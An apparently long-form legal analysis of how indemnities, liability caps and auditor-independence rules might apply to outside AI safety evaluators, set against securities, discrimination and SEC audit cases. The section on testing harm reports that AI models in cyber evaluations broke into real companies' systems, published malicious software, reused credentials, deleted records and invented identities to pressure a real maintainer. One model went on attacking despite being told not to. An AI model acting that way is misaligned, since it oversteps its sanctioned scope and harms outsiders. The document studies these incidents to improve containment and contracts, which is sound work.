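Blair asked for its money back under an indemnity from the start-up. The jury had found that Blair knew about the misleading statements, and the indemnity excluded bad faith and gross negligence, so the courts could have rejected the claim on the contract alone. But they held that enforcing the indemnity would be against public policy. Judge Kaufman reasoned that underwriters who expected to be indemnified would tend to be lax in their investigations. Courts had upheld indemnities for negligence in other fields, where the law aimed to compensate the victim, but the Securities Act was "more concerned with prevention than cure". Kaufman also pointed out that the start-up's payment would ultimately come from its shareholders, some of whom might be investors Blair had misled.

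The court stressed that its decision covered only fault "graver than ordinary negligence". Blair later recovered a third of the loss from the start-up and another third from its president as contribution.

Seitz (1995) extended the rule to ordinary negligence in *Eichenholtz v. Brennan*. Investors sued over four share offerings that had raised money for a racetrack. The racetrack company and its directors settled, and the trial court barred the other defendants from claiming indemnity or contribution from them. First Jersey, an underwriter that hadn't settled, objected because the racetrack company had promised to indemnify it in all four underwriting agreements. First Jersey argued that an indemnity should be valid for an underwriter that was merely negligent or had played a minimal role.

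The appeal court disagreed, holding that an enforceable indemnity would effectively eliminate an underwriter's incentive to investigate, and that the public relied on underwriters' investigations when it invested. First Jersey lost its indemnity but would pay only for its own share of the fault, because the settlement reduced the investors' claim by the settling defendants' share. The court objected to an underwriter shifting its entire liability before anyone had decided who was to blame.

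Much of this reasoning fits an AI evaluator. A developer hires it to examine a product, other people may rely on its findings, and it may be less thorough if somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Preventing harm also matters more than compensating for it when the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for. But the argument applies better to errors in the evaluator's report than to harm caused during testing. An evaluator that lets a model damage a retailer's website looks more like the power company in *Austro* than an underwriter that vouched for a false statement.

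The main obstacle to applying either decision to evaluators is that both interpreted federal statutes. Congress had made underwriters liable to investors and given them a defence if they investigated properly, and an indemnity would have undermined that scheme. An evaluator that tests a model under a private contract has no comparable statutory duty, so a court would be more likely to start from ordinary contract law, which in New York allows an indemnity even for gross negligence.

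The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 would give evaluators a statutory role, which would strengthen the argument for applying the underwriter cases. But outsiders can't sue under the Illinois law, so it would be hard to argue that the legislature relied on private damages to keep auditors careful. A court would have to find that aim in the audit requirement itself or in the penalties the attorney general can seek.

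### AI vendors and discrimination law

Courts have applied similar reasoning outside securities law. PLUS's *Managing AI Deployment Risks* (2026), an article by two lawyers at Dentons, reviews attempts to shift liability for discrimination through indemnities. In a 2010 case, a federal appeal court refused to let a property company pass its whole liability under the Americans with Disabilities Act to its architect. The court described the Act as regulatory rather than compensatory and thought refusing indemnity would encourage care. Other courts have reached the same result under the Fair Housing Act and under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. None of these cases involved an AI vendor, but a customer that wanted its vendor to pay for a biased hiring tool would face the same objection.

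A claim for part of the loss is more likely to succeed under some statutes. In a 2023 decision cited by PLUS, a court let a county seek a proportionate share from the architects of a courthouse that allegedly broke disability law. Courts have also allowed claims that a supplier broke a separate promise, such as a duty to tell its client about defects. If an evaluator agreed to test a developer's hiring model for bias but didn't, the developer could argue that it was suing over the missing test rather than passing on its liability for discrimination.

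PLUS advises companies to negotiate for regular testing and audit rights, because it expects courts to view those terms more favourably than an attempt to shift all the risk.

Winning that argument may still not bring in much money. *The HR Software Loophole* (Tippett, 2026) finds that employers have mostly failed to recover from software companies whose products contributed to discrimination or unpaid wages. Federal courts reject claims for both contribution and indemnity under Title VII and the federal wage law. Employers often have sound claims for breach of contract, but courts routinely enforce the liability caps in their software contracts. A 2021 ransomware attack took the payroll supplier UKG offline for six weeks, and thousands of employers had to estimate their workers' pay. UKG settled a lawsuit by affected workers for $5 million, but almost all later attempts by workers and clients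 to recover wage-related losses failed. Tippett argues that software companies therefore have little incentive to invest in precautions.

Vendors may face more claims directly. The law firm Seyfarth reports that a federal judge in California let job applicants proceed with a claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates. The applicants claim that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. If they succeed, courts may have to decide whether customers can indemnify a vendor for the vendor's own discrimination.

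A new Colorado law restricts indemnities in contracts between a developer and a deployer, the business that uses an automated system to make important decisions about people. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes the provision, which voids any term that indemnifies either party against damages for its own acts or omissions that break the state's discrimination laws, whether or not it was grossly negligent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, adds that the law sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers but gives individuals no new right to sue.

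An outside evaluator is normally neither a developer nor a deployer in this sense, so the ban would probably not cover its contract. Still, the law shows that a legislature can void indemnities for one kind of AI harm without restricting liability caps or other indemnities.

### Fines

Fines are meant to punish whoever broke the law, so courts are warier of letting someone else pay them. American law has no single rule. Kaufman remarked in *Globus* that nobody can insure against their own reckless, wilful or criminal misconduct. California's Civil Code voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act they know is unlawful when they do it. It is less certain whether courts would enforce an indemnity against penalties for careless violations, and the answer may depend on the state and on the statute that imposes the penalty. Regulators sometimes prohibit reimbursement themselves. For example,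 the SEC's standard settlement terms require defendants not to seek it for civil penalties.

English courts are also reluctant to let a company pass on a fine. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), a supermarket chain tried to recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed for the breach. The Court of Appeal held that the liability was personal to the company, so it couldn't recover the fine from them. The case didn't concern an indemnity clause, but a company relying on one would probably meet a similar objection.

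There may be few cases in which an indemnity could cover the Illinois penalties of up to $3 million. If the law covers an auditor's own statements, its good-faith exception should protect an auditor that made an honest mistake, so there would be no penalty to reimburse. An auditor that knowingly lied probably could not enforce an indemnity, though the developer might still be able to pay for its legal defence.

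### What existing law leaves in place

For an evaluator with no statutory role, the main protection left is against the consequences of ordinary negligence. The evaluator can cap its liability for a careless leak, subject in England to the test of reasonableness, and a clearly worded indemnity can make the developer pay for third parties' claims. These protections cover many of the mistakes a competent organisation might realistically make, such as misconfiguring a test environment or failing to notice that a model had passed its tests by exploiting shortcuts.

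Some professions face stricter rules. Statutes ban particular clauses in a few of them, and the SEC has sued the accounting firm Prager Metis over indemnities in its audit contracts. Without a similar rule for AI testing, a court would have little reason to strike down an indemnity just because it covered an evaluator's carelessness.

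## Who pays when a test damages an outsider?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real people and businesses during safety tests. The tests belonged to two outside evaluators: Irregular, a company that checks models for security risks before release, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The Record reported that the disclosures had raised questions about liability. The evaluators' contracts with developers may answer some of them, but no liability terms for these tests appear to have been published.

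### The misconfigured environment at Irregular

Some of Irregular's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into simulated computers and find a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified it on 29 July that one of these exercises had gone wrong. OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and one model exploited the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

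Anthropic had already found similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents in Irregular's environments:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
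- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour, then used a security company's credentials to enter its infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and disclosed that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records.

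The name clash affected more than one developer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single evaluation that involved several customers, so OpenAI's model and Opus 4.7 may have attacked the same website. If they did, the website's owner would have to work out which model did which damage. The developers could also dispute this if each had indemnified Irregular only for its own tests.

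Irregular controlled the environment and chose the fictional name. It normally checks that such names don't belong to anyone, but this time it missed the domain. It also says these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of turns, which made them hard to find among the many legitimate simulated attacks. Developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. A court might accept that Irregular could not have read every log, but the failure to check whether the environment had an internet connection would be harder to excuse.

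Anthropic controlled the prompt in its own tests, and told Claude that there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. To measure what the models could do, it also ran them without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and accepts that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connection or monitoring the tests. If an outsider sued, the two companies' messages about the set-up would probably matter a lot.

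Anthropic was also responsible for how Claude behaved. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

### Open internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had connected the exercise to the internet so that models could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. Between 25 and 28 July, models in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

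In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. GPT-5.6 Sol, among other things, reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true, since a person can waste an afternoon dealing with a fake contributor without losing enough to sue over. The outcome could have been much worse if the maintainer had accepted the code.

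AISI controlled the internet connection, the instructions and the monitoring. The prompt named the simulated networks that models could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it didn't explain how models could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the model to believe that the task was impossible within its intended scope. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It acknowledges that it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

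Anthropic and OpenAI controlled how they trained their models. Responsibility for the missing safeguards is less clear. AISI switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, but it could do so only because the developers trusted it with that access.

An October report strengthens the case for blaming the model as well as the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic would therefore struggle to argue that clearer information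 from AISI would have been enough to prevent the attack.

But the same report could make it harder for evaluators to defend themselves against future claims. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even though, when asked separately, they acknowledged that this would harm real people. After these results, a careful evaluator can't assume that a model will refrain from attacking. In a post alongside the report, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A future claimant could cite that as the standard a competent evaluator should meet. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

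### Dividing a $2 million claim

Suppose each kind of accident cost a business $2 million, and the business sued both the evaluator and the developer and won. Suppose also that the court held the evaluator 70% responsible for the accident in the misconfigured environment and 50% responsible for the one with open internet access. These percentages are invented, and a real court might choose very different ones. The table shows who would finally bear the loss if both parties could pay and the contract had no liability cap.

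| Contract term | Misconfigured environment | Internet access on by design |
|---|---|---|
| No clause | Evaluator $1.4 million; developer $0.6 million | Evaluator $1 million; developer $1 million |
| Developer indemnifies evaluator | Developer $2 million | Developer $2 million |
| Evaluator indemnifies developer | Evaluator $2 million | Evaluator $2 million |
| Developer indemnifies evaluator, except for the evaluator's negligence | Evaluator $1.4 million; developer $0.6 million | Evaluator $1 million; developer $1 million |

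The first and last rows are the same because the evaluator was negligent in both examples, so under the exclusion it still has to pay its own share. The indemnity would still help an evaluator that had done nothing wrong. If the business sued it, the developer could have to pay the evaluator's legal costs, which might be several hundred thousand dollars.

The exclusion is also harder to apply if the parties settle. If they paid the business $2 million before trial, no court would have decided who was negligent. The developer and evaluator could then dispute whether the exclusion applied, and the evaluator might have to pay its own legal costs in that dispute.

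The results also change if the evaluator is small. Suppose it has only $500,000, including its insurance, and the accident happened in the misconfigured environment. In places where the business can collect everything from either defendant, it would probably collect the $2 million from the developer. With no clause, the evaluator would owe the developer $1.4 million but could pay only $500,000, leaving the developer with a loss of $1.5 million. If the evaluator had promised an indemnity, it would owe the full $2 million but could still pay only $500,000, so the developer would lose the same amount. A large developer may therefore gain very little by insisting on an indemnity from a small evaluator.

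In places where each defendant owes only its own share, the business would collect $600,000 from the developer and $500,000 from the evaluator, and lose the remaining $900,000. An indemnity from the developer could cover that loss, which is the best argument for one from the outsider's point of view. The argument is weaker for a government evaluator such as AISI, since the British state can afford to pay $2 million.

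### How drug trials divide the risk

Drug companies and hospitals have faced a similar problem for decades. When a company sponsors a trial of its drug and a hospital gives the drug to patients, either could be at fault for an injury. Under the UK's model Clinical Trial Agreement, a standard contract for commercial trials in NHS hospitals, the sponsor indemnifies the hospital against claims by participants injured by the drug or by procedures that the trial's protocol (its written plan) requires.

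The indemnity has several exceptions. The sponsor doesn't pay to the extent that the injury results from the hospital's "negligent or wrongful acts or omissions or breach of statutory duty", or from its failure to follow the protocol. The hospital must also notify the sponsor promptly, let it take over the defence if it asks to, and make no admissions without its consent. A developer could offer an evaluator much the same protection. Here is an invented example:

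> Developer will indemnify Evaluator against third-party claims for damage that the Model causes during Testing, except to the extent that the damage results from Evaluator's negligence or its departure from the Test Protocol.

For this clause to work, the parties would need a protocol detailed enough to show when someone has departed from it. Anthropic has since written something close to this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which lists practices it has asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to. By default, tests should run without internet access, and evaluators should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what is out of scope, and use a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model breaks the rules.

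If such a protocol had existed earlier, the clause might have treated the two evaluators differently. Irregular's open connection would have departed from the protocol, so Irregular would probably have lost the indemnity for its share even if it could show that it took reasonable care. AISI intended its test to have internet access. If the developers had approved that choice in the protocol, connecting the test would not have departed from it, and the developers would have had to pay for AISI's share unless they proved negligence.

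A protocol would also change what developers are responsible for. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses evaluators' requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and how it agrees on the scope of tests. A developer that approves these requests and the scope of each test would have more influence over how careful the evaluator is, but a court might also assign it more of the blame when something goes wrong.

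The rule against admissions would fit AI testing badly. AISI publicly acknowledged weaknesses in its monitoring and its instructions within about a week of finding the incident, and Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the name clash. These accounts help other evaluators avoid the same mistakes, but under a strict no-admissions rule, an evaluator that published one without the developer's consent could have lost its indemnity. The UK trial agreement makes exceptions for statements required by law and statements made under a hospital's own accident-reporting procedures. An AI testing contract would also need an exception for public incident reports.

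Drug trial participants have consented to some risk, and under industry guidelines, sponsors of patient trials are expected to compensate serious injuries without proof of negligence. The owner of a website that a model attacks during a test has not consented to any risk and has no comparable compensation scheme.

Separating the product's fault from the tester's is also harder. A drug can cause a heart attack in a hospital that does everything right, but in the Irregular incidents, outsiders were harmed only because the environment was open and the models attacked what they found. Since both failures were necessary, an exclusion that applies "to the extent" of the evaluator's negligence gives a court little guidance on what share of the liability to assign to each party.

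### Is testing harm less of a problem than report error?

An indemnity for damage caused during testing seems less worrying than one for errors in the evaluator's report. If the developer pays for a website broken by a test, the evaluator has no obvious reason to describe the model as safer than it is. If the developer also pays when a hospital relies on a mistaken safety report, the evaluator has less to lose from a careless or overly favourable finding. Auditors' independence rules mostly address errors of this second kind, because people rely on an auditor's opinion.

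There is also a stronger case for making the developer pay for harm caused by testing. It built the model and agreed to remove the safeguards, and it usually has more money than the evaluator. Without an indemnity, a small evaluator might refuse to run the most dangerous tests, or restrict them so much that they reveal little. Irregular, for example, argues that realistic tests sometimes require internet access because real attackers use the internet.

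The main reply is that an indemnity for testing harm gives evaluators less reason to be careful about containment, which is mostly their job. The precautions that Irregular missed seem cheap compared with a $2 million claim. A better search for the fictional name might have taken an hour, and checking the connection perhaps not much longer. An evaluator with a deadline of two or three days might skip such checks if the developer would pay for any accident. The outsider can do little to protect itself from a test it doesn't know about.

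I think this reply is right about unlimited indemnities, but it probably overstates how much evaluators currently fear being sued.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks until it told them. Victims can't sue over an attack they don't know about, so the threat of liability was weak with or without an indemnity. Evaluators had other reasons to be careful. After the incidents, Anthropic paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, which could leave an evaluator with much less work.

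Excluding negligence from the indemnity would restore some of the incentive to take care, which is analysed more precisely in the formal model of deterrence. But it would also give both sides a financial interest in how they explain an accident. The evaluator would pay less if the model's behaviour was to blame, and the developer would pay less if the environment was. An accident during a test is also evidence about the model, and the evaluator may need to describe it in its report, so an indemnity clause for testing harm could affect the findings.

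Anthropic's two accounts of the Irregular incidents show how much room there can be for disagreement over the cause. Its July explanation put more weight on the environment, and its September explanation put more on Claude. The revision would have weakened Anthropic's position in a dispute over fault, and another developer might be slower to make one like it, particularly with a claim pending.

One way to reduce this problem is to have somebody else investigate. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. A contract could divide costs based on such a review. The reviewer would need to be independent of both sides, which may be difficult when the few organisations with the necessary expertise also rely on developers for access to their models.

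## Why does the SEC say an indemnified auditor is not independent?

Auditors sometimes have to compensate people who relied on their mistakes. The SEC believes this risk makes auditors more thorough and more willing to challenge their clients, and that an indemnity from the client removes much of the risk. It has taken this view of indemnities for an auditor's own negligence since 1941. Its staff later objected to indemnities against losses from managers' lies as well. That objection is more controversial, because an auditor with such an indemnity may still have to pay for its own negligence.

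### From a 1941 opinion to a 2004 staff answer

The Securities Act of 1933 requires independent accountants to certify the accounts of companies that offer securities to the public. In 1941, the SEC was asked whether an accountant was still independent after accepting an indemnity from a client. The client's board had promised to cover its accountants against all losses and claims over their certification, "other than for their willful misstatements or omissions", so the company would have paid for losses caused by the accountants' carelessness.

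William Werntz, the SEC's chief accountant, argued in Accounting Series Release No. 22 (14 March 1941, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases*, 1968) that immunity from negligence claims removed or greatly weakened "one of the major stimuli to objective and unbiased consideration" of the problems in an audit. An indemnified accountant might carry out fewer checks or not think hard enough about the results. An AI evaluator makes similar choices when it decides how many tests to run and whether to examine a strange transcript more closely.

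The SEC's independence rule didn't mention indemnities in 1941, and it still doesn't. At the time it listed ties such as being the client's director, underwriter or employee, but Werntz relied on SEC decisions that had found other ties just as damaging. In one of them, *A. Hollander & Son*, the accountant, a partner and their wives owned shares in the client worth between 1.5% and 9% of their combined wealth. The SEC rejected the argument that only false accounts or fraud could prove a lack of independence. It wanted to prevent "impalpable and unprovable biases" that an accountant might develop without noticing. On this view, the SEC doesn't need to show that an indemnity made a particular audit worse.

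The Commission itself cited Werntz's opinion within a year. In January 1942 it suspended Kenneth Logan, the auditor of a sugar company, for 60 days. Logan had let the company trade in its own shares through an account in his name, after its president promised him he would lose nothing. The Commission thought the promise showed how far Logan was "removed from the position of accountability for his acts" that an independent accountant needs. It had other reasons to suspend him, since he owned shares in the company and had helped to hide the trading in its accounts.

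In 1982 the SEC moved the opinion into section 602.02.f.i of its Codification of Financial Reporting Policies. It kept nearly all the wording but dropped the phrase "it is my opinion", so one official's answer to a particular inquiry became the agency's published position. In the introduction to that part of the Codification, the SEC warns that the examples are not definitive answers.

The SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant reaffirmed the Commission's long-standing view on 13 December 2004, in the staff guidance mentioned at the start of this reference. The staff repeated that an auditor with an indemnity for its own negligence is not independent. They added that a promise to release, indemnify or hold harmless the auditor for costs resulting from "knowing misrepresentations by management" would also impair independence. Neither the 1941 release nor the Codification had mentioned such promises.

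The SEC says its staff's answers are not rules or statements of the Commission, which has neither approved nor disapproved them, so an auditor can't break the law just by contradicting one. The binding text is Rule 2-01(b), under which the SEC won't recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant isn't capable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that. In their answer on indemnities, the staff predict how the SEC will apply that standard. Other agencies have relied on this answer, including the US bank regulators in a 2006 advisory, which Posner summarises for the law firm Cooley.

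### The accountants' own rule

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, took a more lenient view of clauses about management's dishonesty. Under its ethics ruling 94, a client could agree to release, indemnify and defend the auditor over costs from management's knowing misrepresentations without impairing the auditor's independence.

The AICPA's code covers audits of companies that don't file accounts with the SEC, and it tells members to follow a regulator's rules where those are stricter. An auditor can therefore accept this clause from a family-owned manufacturer and remain independent, but the SEC staff would not consider it independent if it accepted the same clause from a listed company. One possible justification is that a private company's audit has fewer readers, often lenders and owners who can ask to see the auditor's contract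 before relying on its report. People who buy shares on a stock exchange can't realistically do that.

For a time, both positions applied to listed companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee their auditors, adopted ruling 94 as an interim standard, and the SEC approved the board's interim standards in April 2003. Less than two years later, the SEC's staff contradicted the ruling. Under a PCAOB rule, the stricter requirement applies when the board's interim standards conflict with the SEC's rule, and PCAOB staff concluded in a 2006 paper that ruling 94 had "no practical effect" on audits of public companies. But it was arguable whether the SEC staff's answer could override the ruling, because the Commission had approved the ruling as an interim standard and had never approved the answer.

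### MusclePharm and the auditor's legal costs

Elliot Berman made that argument after the SEC charged him in 2016. He was the sole owner of a small Florida firm that audited the 2010 and 2011 accounts of MusclePharm, a Denver company. His *Respondents' Motion for Summary Disposition* (2016) described the charges as the SEC's first attempt to punish an auditor for having indemnities in its engagement letters, the contracts between auditors and their clients.

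MusclePharm had agreed to indemnify the firm against costs from known misrepresentations by MusclePharm's managers and from fraud in which they took part. It had also agreed to pay "reasonable costs and time spent in legal matters" arising from the audit, whether at MusclePharm's request or under a subpoena. When the SEC investigated MusclePharm, Berman handed over documents and testified for two days in April 2014. The firm then asked MusclePharm for $272,000. The SEC's enforcement staff treated the request as a claim under a forbidden indemnity.

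Berman replied that the money was payment for extra work. He had testified about MusclePharm before anyone accused his firm, and when the SEC turned to the firm itself, the firm claimed on its own insurance. He also argued that none of the clauses covered the firm's negligence, because Florida courts enforce an indemnity for a party's own negligence only if the wording is clear. In *Kitchens of the Oceans v. McGladrey & Pullen* (2002), a Florida appeal court refused to let auditors use a similar clause about dishonest managers to cover their own failure to detect a theft. The SEC staff answered that Berman had known the Commission's position and included the clauses anyway.

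A securities defence lawyer writing for Bloomberg BNA accepted that an indemnity may undermine independence but thought the SEC had confused indemnity with reimbursement of expenses. The lawyer warned that without reimbursement, many auditors would turn down some clients for fear of unpredictable legal bills.

Berman's argument about the $272,000 seems fairly strong. Investigators may subpoena an auditor however good its work was, so reimbursing the auditor for its time probably does little to make it careless. But an investigation of the client can easily become an investigation of the auditor, and the same hours of preparation may serve both. A large unpaid claim against a current client is also a problem, because the SEC staff warn that an auditor owed substantial fees may appear to have an interest in the client's financial results. Berman's firm avoided this problem because it had stopped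 working for MusclePharm in 2012. An AI evaluator with a pending indemnity claim against a developer, however, would have a reason to want that developer to stay solvent.

No judge appears to have ruled on these arguments, because the case settled. The SEC (2017) suspended Berman and his firm from auditing public companies but allowed them to apply for reinstatement after two years. In its order, the SEC stated that the indemnities had left the firm without independence. The SEC had also alleged serious failures in the audits, including in how the firm checked MusclePharm's accounting for sales incentives and advertising, so we can infer little from the length of the suspension about how seriously the SEC took the clauses. The SEC reinstated Berman in April 2020.

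### The Prager Metis case

Prager Metis, a New York accounting firm, began auditing public companies regularly after it bought a New Jersey audit firm in August 2018. It had audited only one before then. In September 2023, the SEC sued Prager over indemnities in 87 engagement letters with 62 clients. The letters dated from December 2017 to October 2020 and covered 62 audits, 11 examinations of assets held by investment advisers, and 144 reviews, which are less thorough than audits. Prager earned more than $3 million from this work.

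The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2023) quotes two clauses from the letters. In up to 77 letters, the client agreed to pay Prager's legal costs and any settlement or judgment if a third party made a claim because of inaccurate or incomplete information from the client, "and not any failure on our part to comply with professional standards". In up to 14 letters, the client released Prager from, and indemnified it against, liability and costs "attributable to any knowing misrepresentations by management". This second clause had no exception for Prager's own failings.

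The firm had several warnings:

- In January 2019, a partner who had recently joined told senior colleagues that the indemnity could impair independence, and quoted professional guidance against it. Prager signed 51 more letters with indemnities after that month.
- In June 2019, another new partner warned that the clause might be a problem with the PCAOB or the SEC.
- In December 2019, after talking to a lawyer at its insurer, Prager circulated a template without the indemnities. The covering email didn't mention that they had gone or why. Staff used the old wording in six more letters.
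- In September 2020, PCAOB inspectors told Prager that the indemnities in two letters broke the SEC's rule. It signed the last of the six in October.

Prager meanwhile kept telling clients that it was independent. At least once a year, auditors of public companies must describe to the client's audit committee any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. In an October 2018 letter to one client's board, Prager's list of such relationships read "None".

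In its suit, the SEC argued that Prager's reports described the firm as independent when it was not, and that its clients' filings therefore lacked the independent audits and reviews that the law required. It accused Prager of helping its clients break the law in this way, not of ignoring the staff answer. Indemnifying an auditor can therefore put the client in breach too, which gives a well-advised client a reason to refuse.

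### Prager's defence

Prager asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that no rule bans every indemnity, and that Rule 2-01(b) requires the SEC to consider all relevant circumstances. Most of its letters excluded losses caused by its own failures, whereas the Codification objects to immunity from negligence. Prager also said that it had never invoked the clauses, and that the SEC had to show that Prager's independence was actually impaired.

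In its *Plaintiff's Response in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the SEC answered that independence and good work are separate requirements. It argued that it did not have to allege a bad audit, and that it made no difference whether Prager had ever used the clauses, because investors must also be able to see the auditor as independent. The Commission had decided something similar in *Hollander*. The SEC added that an auditor indemnified against false information has less reason to gather evidence and question managers, even if the indemnity excludes the auditor's own negligence.

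Even this last kind of indemnity could make an auditor less careful. Suppose a company hides a loan from its auditor, and investors sue the auditor. The auditor spends $800,000 on lawyers and settles for $2 million without any finding that it was negligent. Under Prager's clause about inaccurate information, the company might have to repay all $2.8 million. Suppose the auditor could have found the loan by spending $30,000 on checks that professional standards didn't require. Without the clause, the checks would be worth their cost if they reduced the chance of the lawsuit by more than about one percentage point. The clause would leave the auditor little financial reason to do them.

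But the example also shows why the SEC's argument is weaker here than for negligence. The clause affects only checks beyond what the profession requires, and an auditor that skipped a required check would still have to pay for the consequences if a court found that it had done so. The indemnity may also be worth little, because a company that lied about its debts may be bankrupt by the time its auditor needs the money. If the company can pay, some of the cost may fall on shareholders whom the managers also deceived, which was one of Judge Kaufman's objections to the underwriter's indemnity in *Globus*.

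Critics writing on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, went further and argued that the clause about inaccurate information didn't weaken Prager's incentives at all, since it applied only if the firm had met its professional obligations. They said it also gave clients a reason to be truthful. The clause gave Prager no immunity, because investors and the SEC could still sue the firm. The critics objected mainly to the procedure, saying the 2004 answer had radically expanded the Codification into a ban on every indemnity without public consultation or a Commission vote. The Commission had amended Rule 2-01 four times since then and never added the ban.

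The procedural criticism has some force. The SEC's staff added something new in their answer while declaring that nothing had changed, and the SEC has had plenty of opportunities to write it into the rule. But Prager had weaker grounds than Berman to complain of surprise. One of the PCAOB standards that Berman relied on had allowed engagement letters to include indemnities for managers' lies, though it included a warning that the SEC might restrict them. The PCAOB later replaced that standard, and according to a footnote in the current one, indemnities "are not permissible for audits of issuers", meaning companies with publicly traded securities. The critics also discussed only the clause that excluded Prager's own failures, not the one about managers' lies.

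### What the court decided

In February 2024, Judge Robert Scola refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the SEC's case against Prager. Thomson Reuters' *Judge Rejects Audit Firm's Bid to Halt Discovery in SEC Independence Case* reports that he criticised Prager for focusing narrowly on whether any indemnity at all destroys independence. On 29 May, the court declined to dismiss the case.

According to King & Spalding's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss SEC Claims for Independence Violations* (2024), the court avoided deciding whether every indemnity is forbidden by pointing to facts specific to Prager, including the warnings from its partners and the PCAOB. A warning does not obviously make an auditor less objective. The warnings seem more relevant to whether Prager acted knowingly or recklessly, which the SEC needed to show to prove that Prager helped clients break the law. They are also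 some evidence of how an informed person would see the clauses, which is close to the test in Rule 2-01(b).

The court also rejected the argument that an indemnity is harmless if it excludes negligence. It reasoned that an auditor's independence may still suffer if it has less incentive to investigate what its client says. Prager had cited the Codification and the staff answer to show that only immunity from negligence mattered, but the court noted that both carry disclaimers. Those disclaimers kept the SEC from treating the guidance as law, but they also meant Prager could not assume that indemnities the guidance didn't mention were allowed.

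At this stage of a case, a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they could succeed. Prager settled before a final decision, so it remains unclear whether an indemnity that excludes the auditor's negligence would break the rule without the ignored warnings. The SEC (2024) announced in September that the firm would pay $1 million in penalties and $205,000 in repaid profits and interest, together roughly 40% of its fees from the work. Prager also accepted a censure and permanent injunctions.

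On the same day, Prager agreed to pay a separate $745,000 penalty over its audits of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The SEC alleged that Prager lacked the competence to audit FTX and did not understand the exchange's relationship with a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. The SEC did not blame these alleged failures on an indemnity, and Prager began the FTX work in February 2021, after the last of the 87 letters, so the case does not show that indemnities lead to bad audits.

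Parties other than the SEC can also use the rule. In its brief, the SEC cited a 2015 lawsuit against the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which a Florida judge ruled before trial that the firm had lacked independence because of prohibited indemnity language. An auditor that accepts an indemnity to protect itself may give claimants another argument against it.

### How AI evaluation differs from a financial audit

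The SEC's rule works because of several features of financial auditing, most of which AI evaluation lacks or has only in part.

| Feature | Audit of a public company | AI evaluation today |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires the audit | Yes | Mostly not; Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028 |
| An official definition of independence | Yes, Rule 2-01 | No equivalent identified |
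| People who rely on the report | Investors | Some customers, insurers and governments, depending on the report |
| A regulator that can reject the report | Yes, the SEC | No equivalent identified |
| Liability for careless work | Yes | Often unsettled |

Public companies must be audited, so the SEC can ban a contract clause with little risk that companies will stop hiring auditors. But most AI developers could respond to an unwelcome rule by commissioning fewer outside tests.

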